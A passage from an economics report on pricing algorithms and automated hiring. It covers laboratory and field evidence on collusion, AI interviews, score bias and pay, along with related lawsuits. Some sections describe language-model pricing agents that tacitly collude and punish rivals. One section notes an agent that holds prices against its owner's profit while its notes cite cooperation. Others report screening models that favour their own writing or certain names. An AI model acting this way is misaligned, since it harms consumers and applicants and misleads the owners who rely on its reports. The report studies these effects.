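Compared with cooperation, the cycle costs the participant 15 per round and the algorithm user 105. Participants used the cycle in about a third of the markets where only one seller had handed over pricing. Normann and colleagues think these participants were willing to earn less to beat their opponent. The algorithm users who lost out had good reason not to use the algorithm again, and its use declined from game to game. By the later games, both sellers handed over pricing in only about a quarter of the markets.

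Participants who could override the algorithm unintentionally prolonged punishments. After a price cut, the algorithm advised charging 1, but participants often charged more, perhaps because 1 seemed needlessly low. The algorithm recommended a return to 4 only after both sellers had charged 1 in the same round, so charging more delayed that recommendation. Many participants also ignored the advice to charge 4.

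A language model might handle this better, because it could recognise the cycle and stop forgiving its rival. It could also explain to a sceptical manager why a low price today might allow a higher one later. Companies rarely lose money just to beat a competitor, and a pricing manager who did so might lose her job. So the experiment is only weak evidence of how often real companies would undercut or override collusive software.

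### The experiment that is still missing

In all these language-model experiments, costs stay the same for hundreds of periods, and no new firm arrives to undercut the others. Owners never rewrite a prompt or switch to another model after a bad month. Laboratory markets could include these changes, but researchers would need company records to learn which models, prompts and data real companies choose and how often their managers intervene.

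Laboratory experiments could still show why prices are high, which matters for choosing a remedy. Suppose two language models in the coffee market have settled on a price of 7, at which each firm earns 20. Researchers could copy the market at that point, replace one seller with a challenger and let it search for the most profitable plan over many rounds. They could restart each attempt from the same point, as Fish and colleagues did when they inserted notes.

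If the remaining model punishes price cuts, staying at 7 should be the challenger's best option. If the model just isn't experimenting, the challenger can charge 6.25 and earn about 21.1 as long as the other price stays at 7. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could calculate the best plan exactly for Q-learners because a Q-learner's whole strategy fits in a table. A language model has no such table, so the challenger would have to learn by trial and error. Bichler and colleagues also consider this kind of test a necessary next step.

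A second stage could test whether prices stay high because the models punish price cuts or because owners have delegated pricing, which can also make price cuts unprofitable. Owners would receive the profits and could secretly change the model or its instructions between rounds. If high prices depend on a commitment that rivals can trust, prices should fall once owners can secretly abandon that commitment. Tacit collusion could survive if the models still detected and punished price cuts. The researchers should also change the unit cost without warning. A model that keeps charging 7 when its unit cost rises to 8 is not pursuing its owner's profit, even if its notes cite cooperation as the reason.

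Such an experiment would be slow, because a full run of 1,000 periods with the small DeepSeek model took two to three days and a challenger might need thousands of attempts. Shorter runs with a faster model would be a sensible start, particularly with one that real pricing companies use.

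## Have prices risen where firms adopted pricing algorithms?

Prices have risen in some markets. Margins rose at German petrol stations once every local competitor had adopted pricing software, and American landlords who use the same pricing software as one another seem to charge slightly more than they would if they competed. But on Amazon, prices fell when sellers first adopted pricing software. Unlike laboratory experiments, these field studies include changing costs and managers who can intervene. However, researchers can rarely inspect the software, and sometimes they have to guess which firms use it.

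### Why a rise in margins is not enough

Firms choose when to adopt pricing software, so simply comparing users with non-users can mislead. A landlord may buy the software because the neighbourhood is booming, in which case rents would have risen anyway. Firms may also stop using it, as many participants did in the experiment by Normann and colleagues, who warn that studies that ignore this choice may overestimate the risk of collusion.

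Even if the software caused the rise, there are at least two possible reasons why. Suppose demand in the coffee market alternates between weak and strong, with the constant 12 replaced by 9 when demand is weak and 15 when it is strong, as in the earlier example for Harrington and Ortner's model.

| | Price, weak and strong periods | Sales per firm, weak and strong periods | Average price | Average margin per unit sold |
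|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 6 and 6 | 3 and 9 | 6 | 3.00 |
| Software follows demand, firms compete | 5 and 7 | 4 and 8 | 6 | 3.33 |
| Software follows demand and maximises joint profit | 6 and 9 | 3 and 6 | 7.5 | 5.00 |

Software that only adjusts prices to demand raises the average margin by 11%, even though the firms still compete and the average price is unchanged. A study of periods of strong demand would therefore find higher prices whether or not the software coordinated them. When demand is weak, the coordinated price is the same as the price before the software was adopted, so a study of those periods could miss coordination completely.

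To distinguish better pricing from weaker competition, researchers need data on sales as well as prices, in good times and bad. If firms using the software cut prices and sell more in a slump, the software is following demand. Researchers can also study firms without local competitors, whose margins can rise through better pricing but not through weaker competition.

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, add a test based on how many local rivals use the software. If the software only follows demand, its users' prices and sales should rise or fall together as more rivals adopt it. For example, in a weak coffee market, a firm that adopts alone charges 5.25 and sells 4.5 units, but once its rival adopts too, it charges 5 and sells 4. In a strong market, the rival's adoption raises the firm's price from 6.75 to 7 and its sales from 7.5 to 8. Coordination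 would instead raise prices and reduce sales.

### Petrol stations where every rival adopts

German petrol stations have to disclose their prices, so both pricing software and researchers can use the data. The software became widely available there in 2017, and Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to margins. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred this from sudden changes in how stations set prices.

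Clark and Ershov (2023), a short article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, uses four signs that a station had adopted a pricing algorithm: how often it changed its price each day, how quickly it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to local weather. For each sign, they found the week with the sharpest change. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, mostly in the summer of 2017.

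Adopters may have differed from other stations in ways that also affected their margins. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that headquarters might subsidise the software for reasons unrelated to any one station. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

The published study found that margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted a pricing algorithm. Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40%, compared with markets where no station had adopted one. The pump price rises by a much smaller percentage. If a station earned 8 cents on a litre sold for €1.40, a 40% higher margin would add about 3 cents, or 2%, to the price.

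Better forecasting cannot be the main explanation, because it should also help a station that has no competitors. After every station in a market had adopted the software, stations became more likely to cut their price immediately when a rival did, which makes price cuts less attractive. They were no more likely to respond to a price rise. According to the software's developers, most stations let it run without human intervention, so managers probably did not undo its pricing as participants did in the laboratory.

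This is good evidence of softer competition, but it doesn't show that the software learned to collude. Stations may react quickly because their software learned to punish price cuts, or because someone programmed it to match them. The result fits less well with Brown and MacKay's theory of unequal speeds, which predicts higher prices even if only one firm gets faster software. However, one firm's faster software raises margins by only 2% to 7% in the coffee market, and the petrol study could have missed an effect that small.

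The main weakness is that the researchers had to infer adoption. A brand that changed its pricing policy in 2017 without buying software could look like an adopter. Predicting adoption from the brand doesn't solve this, because the new policy would also come from headquarters. The data also don't show whether neighbouring stations bought the same program. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of petrol-pricing software, which would help with both problems.

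Limiting how often fuel stations can raise prices may not lower prices for drivers. A German rule recently replaced seven or eight price spikes a day with a single increase at midday. ZEW and DICE, the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics, compared about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the change. Margins rose significantly, particularly on petrol, and the researchers link this to the more predictable timing. The study covered only a short period and did not test the effect of algorithms.

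### Rents in good times and bad

Unlike the petrol study, the rental study has data on sales and a list of who used which software. Calder-Wang and Kim collected rents and occupancy rates (the share of apartments let) for buildings in 50 American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They identified users from conference surveys, press releases and social media. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings, with 34% of the apartments, used pricing software. Nearly all of that software was either YieldStar or LRO. RealPage, which settled a US government antitrust lawsuit in November 2025, owned YieldStar throughout and bought LRO in 2017.

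During the recession of 2008 to 2010, users of the software charged lower rents and filled more apartments than non-users with similar buildings in the same metropolitan area. During the recovery, from 2014 to 2016, they charged higher rents and had more vacancies. The results were similar when the researchers predicted a building's adoption of the software from how common it was in other cities where the building's management company worked. The lower rents in the recession are strong evidence that the software adjusted rents to demand, as the optimists predict, because coordination alone would not have lowered them.

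There are also signs of coordination. Users charged more and had lower occupancy in neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same product. The number of neighbours using the other product made no clear difference. Software that only responds to demand would not produce higher prices together with lower occupancy, but higher local costs could.

Nobody outside the industry observes firms' costs directly, which makes it hard to tell competition from joint profit maximisation. A coffee price of 7 could result from firms competing with a unit cost of 4.5 or maximising their joint profit with a unit cost of 2. Calder-Wang and Kim first estimated how tenants in ten cities respond to rents, then calculated the costs that each theory implies. A building's true costs should not depend on how many similar buildings nearby compete for its tenants, so the better theory is the one whose implied costs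 are less related to such competition.

For 2009 to 2017, the data fit joint profit maximisation among users of the same product better than competition between them. The test statistics were 2.67 for LRO and 2.93 for RealPage's own software, both above the 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. The test found no clear evidence that users of one product coordinated with users of the other.

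Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added $25 a month to the average user's rent in 2019. Across 4.2 million apartments, that comes to about $1.26 billion a year, although the paper puts the annual total at $1.5 billion. The $25 is the difference between the profit margins the two theories imply, not an observed rent increase. It also leaves out the effect of the software adjusting rents to demand. In Seattle in 2009, that adjustment lowered users' rents by more than coordination raised them, but by 2019 both were pushing rents up.

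An article from PYMNTS puts the estimate at about 1.5% of rents, far less than a typical cartel adds to prices. It attributes the gap to high occupancy, as in the model by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol. The demand estimates suggest another reason, which is that landlords gain little by coordinating. When tenants leave a building because of the rent, 79% move to housing outside the data set. If the rest spread evenly across the other buildings, only about 7% of the tenants a landlord lost would go to buildings with pricing software.

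Calder-Wang and Kim found no measurable effect on rents or occupancy in the year after RealPage bought LRO. If common ownership of the two products had increased coordination, rents should have risen most where the market had been split between them. They think there was no measurable effect because the products kept separate databases and operations, and they cite company statements to that effect. The result is therefore only weak evidence against coordination, though it doesn't support coordination either.

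The data are also annual, so they cannot show how landlords react to each other from week to week. They list each building under its 2019 management company for every year, which probably makes the differences between users and non-users look smaller than they were.

A more serious limitation is that the test compares only two theories, and another might fit better than both. For example, Harrington and Ortner's profit-seeking software developer would recommend lower rents in weak markets and higher rents in strong ones without raising the average. Shared information can also change rents without collusion, and Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, have developed a method to check which rents shared information could explain. Calder-Wang and Kim themselves mention that software might set rents too high because it ignores how rivals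 will respond.

The rental study therefore supports the prediction that a shared supplier softens competition more than it supports the prediction that algorithms learn to collude. It also provides the only independent estimate of the cost to tenants discussed here. *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*, from the White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA, 2024), estimates that cost too, but it takes its figures for tenants' responses from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper. The newer version puts those responses about a third lower, so the CEA's estimate would need recalculating.

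### Price cuts and price cycles on Amazon

Many Amazon sellers use much simpler software that sets their price based on a rival's. Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* compared prices before and after sellers adopted these tools. Adopters cut their prices by 17% on average, and market prices fell by almost 10%. This supports the optimists, at least at first.

The companies that sell the software then found a way to avoid such price wars. Suppose two sellers of a phone case each use software that undercuts the other by a cent, and the price has dropped from $20 to $11. One seller's software can be set to return to $20 every night. The other seller's software follows to $19.99, because its only instruction is to stay a cent below. The price then starts to fall again. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, this "resetting" eventually raised rivals'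 prices and market prices by 11.4%.

If a market went through both changes, its price would end up about where it started. The two averages come from different groups of markets, though, so this is only a rough comparison.

Resetting works because the rival has delegated its pricing to a rule that follows price rises. The rival doesn't have to fear punishment, so this is better evidence that delegation softens competition than that algorithms learn to collude. Musolff's model implies that the average price over a cycle would be the monopoly price, and that prices could rise significantly if sellers kept using the existing tools. But these cycles were still rare in the data, even though every product in the sample had at least one seller with repricing software. It was also a convenience sample, so the percentages may not apply to Amazon as a whole.

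*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025), another study of Amazon, links software to lower prices for a different reason. If sellers' software also bids for advertising and learns to bid less against rival programs, sellers' costs fall and they can pass some of the saving on to customers. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher* reports that the study used nearly 2,400 repeated product searches. Prices fell in categories where algorithmic pricing was widespread and shoppers considered few options.

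If the explanation is right, the software does collude, but on advertising, and buyers benefit. The evidence for it is fairly weak because the researchers inferred the use of algorithms from how closely sellers' prices moved together, as slides by Zhao show. Sellers who buy from the same wholesaler may change their prices together even without software.

### Gains that do not need weaker competition

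A firm can lose money by changing its prices too rarely. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studied nine hotels where an outside company's software recommended room rates and managers made the final decision. Managers changed the price of a given room and date about once a month, while the software changed its recommendation four times as often.

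The developer wants managers to act on its advice because higher hotel revenues help it win customers, so it has a reason to exaggerate. Garcia and his co-authors estimate that when the best price rises by €10, the software recommends a rise of about €12. Managers seem to expect this exaggeration. When they enter their own price, they change it by only 0.72% for every 1% change in the recommendation.

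When managers change a price, though, they copy the recommendation in 84% of cases, and in 95% when the recommendation has moved by more than 10% of the current price. Copying takes one click, while setting a different price takes time and thought. Human oversight may therefore be weakest when the software proposes a large change.

Compared with never changing prices, the managers' decisions reduced the hotels' losses from badly set prices by only 1% to 2%. Garcia and colleagues calculate that full delegation to the software would reduce them by 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of the gain would come from changing prices more often, and the rest from removing the exaggeration and saving managers' time. This supports the prediction that software responds efficiently to demand, but no hotel in the study delegated its pricing. The estimate also covers only the hotels' losses, not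 what guests would pay if every hotel in a town delegated its pricing.

Evidence from a much wider range of firms points in a similar direction. In *The rise of AI pricing*, Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026) matched job adverts with the accounts of listed American companies. They counted an advert as an AI pricing job if it asked for AI skills and contained the word "pricing", and they measured markups as sales divided by the cost of goods sold. For each percentage point increase in the AI share of a firm's pricing jobs between 2010 and 2023, its markup grew by an extra 0.26% in total over those years.

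That is a small effect. Across all American employers, the AI share of pricing jobs rose by only about 1.2 percentage points between 2010 and early 2024, which would correspond to about 0.3% of extra markup growth. The estimate was statistically significant only after Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences between firms, such as size and productivity. The link was much stronger among medium-sized firms, at about 1.2% of extra markup growth per percentage point, with no clear link among small or large ones.

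Firms that hired more for AI pricing also grew faster in sales and employment. This fits better with software helping a firm understand its customers than with firms coordinating prices, which usually reduces sales. In the model that Adams and colleagues use to explain their results, the firm has no competitors and raises its markup by learning about demand. But growth could instead lead to the hiring, since firms that are already growing may find it easier to recruit AI specialists. The job adverts also miss firms that buy their software from outside, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of a shared supplier.

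### What would settle the question, and why airlines are harder

A comparison like the one for petrol stations is possible for airlines that use AI pricing tools, such as Delta and Virgin Atlantic. If AI raises fares by weakening competition, fares should rise more on routes where several airlines compete than on routes with only one. If AI mainly identifies the most each traveller will pay, fares could rise on both.

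Airline fares are harder to interpret than rents. An empty seat is worthless after take-off, and the travellers who will pay the most often book late, so fares can rise before departure without any coordination. Calder-Wang and Kim warn against using their test in such markets. Researchers would need the full booking history of each flight, including how many seats were left and which fares the AI had set.

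For most markets, the most useful data are in the software companies' records, which should show which firms bought each product and when, what prices it recommended, what prices those firms charged and how much they sold. With these records and data on the firms' costs, researchers would not have to guess which firms had adopted the software or work out costs from a theory.

Even with these records, researchers would not know why a firm adopted the software when it did. A software company could solve this by introducing its product in randomly chosen towns, at one petrol station in some and at every station in others. If a second company took part, some towns could use one company's software at every station and others could use a mix of both. If margins rose only where all stations used the same product, the shared supplier would be the likely cause. If margins also rose in the mixed towns,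 learned collusion and fast reactions would both remain possible causes. Delaying the software's responses by a day in some towns would show how much speed matters, but the delay might also weaken any punishment the software had learned. To distinguish learned collusion from fast reactions, researchers would have to run copies of the software and check whether it punishes price cuts or just matches them.

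An experiment that might raise prices for whole towns would be hard to justify, but a competition authority could learn much the same from outages if it could demand the records. When a supplier's pricing system fails for a few days, its customers have to set prices themselves. The authority could then check whether margins fall more in towns where all the stations use that supplier than in towns where only one does.

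## Does automated hiring pick better workers, and what happens to pay?

Hiring is easier to study than pricing because employers can randomly assign applicants to software or a person, and several have let researchers do so. In these experiments, recruiters who relied on AI interviews hired at least as well as before, and AI scores predicted applicants' later careers better than human scores did. But many applicants dropped out when they faced an automated interview. Researchers have much less evidence on pay.

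### AI interviewers and human decisions

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran the largest experiment with a company that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 67,000 eligible applications to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and disclosed at the start of the call that it was an AI. Applicants then took a test of English and analytical skills. In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test and decided whether to make an offer, so the experiment tests only how well AI conducts interviews.

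| Out of every 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed after a month | 46 | 54 |

In relative terms, offers rose by 12%, job starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%. Only 15% of the company's recruiters surveyed had expected AI interviews to lead to more offers.

The gain in retention came from more applicants starting work. Recruiters made more offers after AI interviews, and 73% of those who accepted one started the job, compared with 69% after human interviews. Among people who started, 82% in both groups were still there a month later, so the AI interviews didn't produce hires who stayed longer.

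Jabarian and Henkel think the AI collected more useful information. Its interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five in the recruiters' interviews. Speed may also have helped, since AI interviews took place much sooner and applicants in this industry often apply to several recruiters at once. But recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI interview, which offset some of the time saved, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

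Recruiters might also have been more lenient. They gave AI interviews slightly higher marks than their own, although the applicants' English test scores were slightly lower. But if they had simply lowered their standards, the extra hires should have done worse, and there is no sign of that within the first month. In the 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the hires were no less productive. The study covers only one company filling entry-level jobs, and Jabarian said in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. After completing the study, he took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company.

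Of the applicants in the Philippines who chose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI. They knew that a person would make the hiring decision, and the AI could interview them straight away. By contrast, an American survey cited in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) found that about two-thirds of people would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions. In the Philippines, about 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant refused to go on talking to a machine, and another 7% had technical problems.

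AI interviews also helped recruiters choose candidates for technical jobs. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) had 1,108 applicants for four such jobs complete an AI interview, then gave the AI's report to only some of the recruiters. Hiring managers, who didn't know which recruiters had seen a report, interviewed the finalists and passed 46% of those shortlisted with the report and 29% of those shortlisted without it. In a second experiment, with 34,493 applications for one junior job, requiring an AI interview raised the finalists' pass rate by 20 percentage points.

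The reports probably helped by showing which applicants had exaggerated their skills. In the second experiment, about a fifth of the applicants who completed the interview had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent expert who checked 60 interviews agreed with 96% of such judgements.

Both estimates are very imprecise, though. The first is compatible with an effect of anywhere from about 1 to 34 points, and the second with no effect. Aka and colleagues measured success in a later interview, not success in the job. They expect smaller gains for experienced applicants, whose résumés already contain more information. Two of the researchers work at the company that makes the interviewing software.

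### Scores against recruiters' judgement

An employer could go further and let software score the applicants. The best-known evidence on what happens when managers overrule such scores predates language models. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could ignore the rating. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it. Carrier Management (2015) reported that greens stayed 12 days longer than yellows, who stayed 17 days longer than reds. The median stay was only about three months, so 12 days is a substantial difference.

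Managers who more often passed over a green applicant for a yellow one ended up with hires who left sooner, even when they had similar applicants to choose from. In the model of discretion described earlier, overrides help only if managers are right often enough, and these managers apparently weren't. But the comparison isn't random, and managers who overrule the test may also run less pleasant workplaces, which would make people leave. A manager who chose the fastest worker, knowing that the worker might soon leave for something better, would also look like a poor judge if researchers measured only how long hires stayed.

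In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI scores of job applicants. About 1,000 applicants for three jobs in the American tech sector recorded answers to standard questions. Professional recruiters watched or listened to the recordings, while a commercial AI tool scored only the transcripts. A year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found a new job, who had left unemployment and who held a senior post.

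The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and a good or bad first answer influenced how they marked the rest. The AI had neither problem, even though it had learned from human ratings of more than 125,000 interviews. This may be because the effects of different raters' moods and tiredness cancel out over that many interviews, although prejudices that most raters share would not.

The AI may also have predicted careers so well because some of the employers that later considered these applicants used the same scoring tool. More than 60% of the hundred largest American companies used this interview platform. If employers shared the tool, its scores would predict who got hired even if the scores had nothing to do with ability. Records of how well people did their jobs would avoid this problem.

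Most hiring software also learns only from people the company has already interviewed or hired. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested a remedy for this weakness on applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. Their algorithm adds an exploration bonus to an applicant's score when it has seen few similar applicants. The algorithm is a version of UCB, the method that kept prices high when two copies of it competed.

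Suppose a hiring algorithm has data on thousands of applicants from one university, and estimates that 10% of those interviewed would be hired. It has data on only a few applicants with an unusual degree, and its estimate for them is 8%, but the true figure could easily be 14%. A standard algorithm picks the first applicant. An algorithm that adds a bonus of 1 point for the familiar background and 6 for the unusual one scores them 11 and 14, so it picks the second applicant for the interview. If people with that degree then do badly, both the estimate and the bonus fall. HR Dive lists unusual college majors, places and work histories among the features that earn a bonus.

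The algorithm chose a more diverse group of applicants than the company's own recruiters did, and its choices were more likely to be hired after an interview. Li and colleagues report that standard algorithms also improved hiring rates but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. An employer can thus improve both the quality and the diversity of its shortlist, at least by this measure of quality. The measure depends on the company's own hiring decisions, so an applicant whom biased interviewers would have rejected counts as a bad choice. The test also used past applications, so nobody knows how applicants the company never interviewed would have done.

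### Who drops out and who gets turned down

In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, 85% of applicants in the control group confirmed that they were still interested in the job. Only 40% of those asked to record an interview did so. Among those offered a live video interview with a person, 68% took part, though that group had just 94 members. In the test by Aka and colleagues, 75% of those invited to an AI interview dropped out.

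Recorded interviews made the applicant pool much smaller but no better, because weak applicants were no more likely to leave than strong ones. Among the tenth of applicants with the best CV scores, completion fell from 92% in the control group to 44%, roughly the same proportional drop as for everyone else. People who finish an AI interview seem to want a job more than those who don't. In Aka and colleagues' data, even those who failed the interview were more likely to have a new job five months later than those who never completed it.

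Most of the burden falls on applicants. The 1,108 interviews for four jobs lasted 30 to 40 minutes each, taking applicants between 550 and 740 hours in total. Recruiters' time used to limit how many people a company would interview. In a separate survey by Avery and colleagues, people invited to a recorded interview guessed that 35% of applicants had received the same invitation, compared with 21% for a live interview. They also considered the recorded interview less fair. People who held either belief tended to be less willing to take part.

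Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, while women and men in the control group were equally likely to continue. But the AI rated women and underrepresented minorities about 0.2 standard deviations higher than the recruiters did, and the share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on a shortlist based on its scores. An employer that introduces recorded interviews but has people score them would therefore lose women who don't complete the interview, without the increase from AI scoring to offset the loss.

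Tests of language models that screen résumés are less encouraging. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which such models favoured names associated with white people and with women, and ranked Black men's names lowest. The interview tool read only transcripts, not résumés, which may explain part of the difference. Removing names is a sensible precaution, but a language model can often infer race or sex from a school, a club or a gap in employment.

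Even applicants outside any disadvantaged group can lose out because of the tool they used to write their application. Pagan and colleagues had 11 language models write cover letters for 500 candidates, and had nine of these models score the letters from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letter, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate. Letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a free model that runs on a laptop, scored 0.53 points below it. When the evaluators also saw the CV, the largest average advantage shrank to 0.12 points. Some models also favoured their own letters, by up to 0.22 points, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did not.

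These effects are small next to the gap of about 2.25 points between strong and middling candidates, but they matter near the cut-off. In the worst combination, where strong candidates used a disfavoured model and weaker ones used a favoured model, about two in 25 strong candidates lost their place. Pagan and colleagues also cite Xu and co-authors, who found a much larger bias. In their study, models chose résumés they had written over human-written ones 67–82% of the time, and applicants who used the employer's model were 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted. The two results are compatible because Xu and co-authors mostly compared AI writing with human writing, while Pagan and colleagues compared AI writing with other AI writing, so people who still write their own applications have the most to lose.

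One worry about automated hiring is monoculture, in which the same people are rejected everywhere. In the paper by Pagan and colleagues, the nine AI evaluators came from several companies but ranked candidates almost identically, with an average rank correlation above 0.9. Human evaluators in the experiment by Avery and colleagues agreed less, with a correlation of 0.66. The comparison is rough, partly because Pagan and colleagues deliberately picked one strong and one weaker group for each job, which makes agreement easier. Some agreement is also desirable, since good evaluators should recognise the same good candidates. But if one model underrates an applicant, applying to an employer that uses a different model is unlikely to help.

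### When everyone can write a good application

Employers used to learn something from a tailored cover letter because writing one took effort, which able or keen applicants were more willing to make. Suppose half of all applicants are strong, and 80% of the strong ones but only 20% of the weak ones write a good letter. If an employer interviews only people with good letters, 80% of those it interviews will be strong. If AI lets everyone write a good letter, that figure drops to 50%, the same as choosing applicants at random.

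Strong applicants lose the most from this because they can no longer stand out. Pagan and colleagues cite Galdin and Silbert, who studied the online labour platform Freelancer.com and estimate that widespread AI writing causes high-ability workers to be hired 19% less often. They also cite Wiles and Horton, who gave generative AI to both employers and job seekers and found that applications rose but matches did not improve.

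This helps explain why employers want automated interviews, which test skills that applicants can now only claim in a letter. The interviews may not stay informative for long if applicants use AI to answer the questions too. Employers could respond with supervised tests or paid trial days, but these cost more, so employers might instead go back to hiring people they already know.

### What happens to pay

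Picking better workers does not necessarily raise wages. In the warehouse example, each worker adds 30 an hour and earns 20. Suppose an AI interview shows that one applicant would add 36. If no other employer can see the result, she has no better offer, and the warehouse can still pay her 20. She would benefit if she could take her score to a rival. If employers shared scores, workers whom the software rates highly would benefit, but those it underrates could have trouble getting a good offer from any employer.

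Interviews may also collect the information that critics of personalised pay worry about most. In the experiment in the Philippines, recruiters checked whether each applicant's salary expectations fitted the range on offer, about $280 to $435 a month. An employer that stored thousands of such answers could use them to estimate the least that each kind of applicant would accept, though nothing suggests that this company did so. Job seekers don't seem to take automation as a sign of low pay. In the survey by Avery and colleagues, people expected about $37 an hour whether the interview was live or recorded.

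The most direct evidence on algorithmic pay comes from ride-hailing. In a 2025 study, *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford used records of 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers to compare pay before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing. Under this system, an algorithm sets the fare and the driver's pay for each trip. After the change, drivers earned less and spent more time waiting, and Uber kept a larger share of fares. Pay also became less predictable and more unequal.

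Uber has disputed the findings. It guarantees British drivers at least the minimum wage from when they accept a trip until they drop off the passenger, but not while they wait for a trip.

These results fit the prediction that software will strengthen employers' power over pay, but part of the fall in pay could have other causes. Suppose a driver makes two trips an hour at a fare of 10 and keeps 75%, so he earns 15 an hour. If his share falls to 70% and longer waits reduce him to 1.8 trips an hour, he earns 12.6. The lower share accounts for only 1.0 of the lost 2.4, and waiting accounts for the rest. Waits could have grown because more drivers joined, which would have lengthened waits under the old system too. The drivers also volunteered their data, and those who suspected their pay had fallen may have been more willing to do so.

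The larger share that Uber keeps is harder to attribute to a surplus of drivers alone, although a surplus would help Uber take more. To show that the algorithm pays each driver the least they will accept, researchers would need to see it offer different drivers different pay for the same trip at the same time. Trip records contain only accepted offers.

Evidence from ordinary jobs is even weaker. The closest comparison is the research mentioned earlier on pay cuts by managers with MBAs, but it doesn't show whether software has the same effect.

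### Lawsuits and hiring rules

No court has yet decided whether widely used hiring software discriminates. The leading American case, *Mobley v. Workday*, began in 2023. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and been rejected every time. Workday sells the software but does not employ the recruiters who use it, so the case also tests whether a supplier can be liable for its customers' decisions.

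In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reported that a judge has since let claims under California law go ahead because Workday has its headquarters in the state. The plaintiffs now also want to represent classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability.

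On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to refuse the classes and break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that employers switch on and configure the disputed features themselves, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. The judge is due to hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

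Comparing employers is a good idea, but this comparison proves little. Most applications fail with or without AI, so almost any applicant will have many rejections from both kinds of employer. A useful test would compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications. Workday says the data the two sides exchanged do not include applicants' ages, which makes discrimination hard to prove or disprove.

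Some American laws put more responsibility on employers. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that, since October 2026, a Connecticut law has barred employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims. New York City requires independent audits of hiring software for bias by race and sex, with fines of up to $1,500 a day. A state audit in December 2025 found fault with the city's enforcement. The required bias audits don't cover age, so they would not have supplied the missing figures in the Workday case.

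The European Union's AI Act would go further. It classes software for recruiting, promoting, dismissing and monitoring workers as high-risk. Suppliers will have to manage its risks, check the data they train it on and document how it works. Employers will have to tell applicants and staff that they are using it, and assign competent people to oversee it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027.

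Until then, European applicants depend mostly on older laws against discrimination and on data-protection law, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face important decisions made by software alone. An employer can avoid the restriction by having a person decide, as the company in the Philippines did, but that person must do more than approve whatever the software recommends.

### The records that would show who gains

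Outsiders can test some aspects of automated hiring without employers' help. *Can AI Judge You?*, a 2026 audit of four language models, starts with résumés that meet every requirement of a job in India, then removes or adds one or more qualifications. It also submits each résumé 20 times because a model's answers may vary. This kind of test can show whether a model follows the job description, but not whether the candidates it favors would do the job better.

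To show whether automated hiring picks better workers, employers would have to release the software's score for every applicant, whom they hired, and how those people performed. They should also record each time a manager overruled the score, with the reason the manager gave before knowing the result. Length of employment is easy to collect but isn't enough, because people also stay in jobs when they have no alternative.

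Even complete records would not show how rejected applicants would have performed. An employer could find out by sending a small random share of applicants, say 2%, to recruiters regardless of their scores and keeping those scores hidden. If those hired from this group did as well as high scorers, the software would not be improving the employer's choices. The exploration bonus produces similar information at lower cost, but it focuses on unusual applicants, so it would miss errors about familiar ones.

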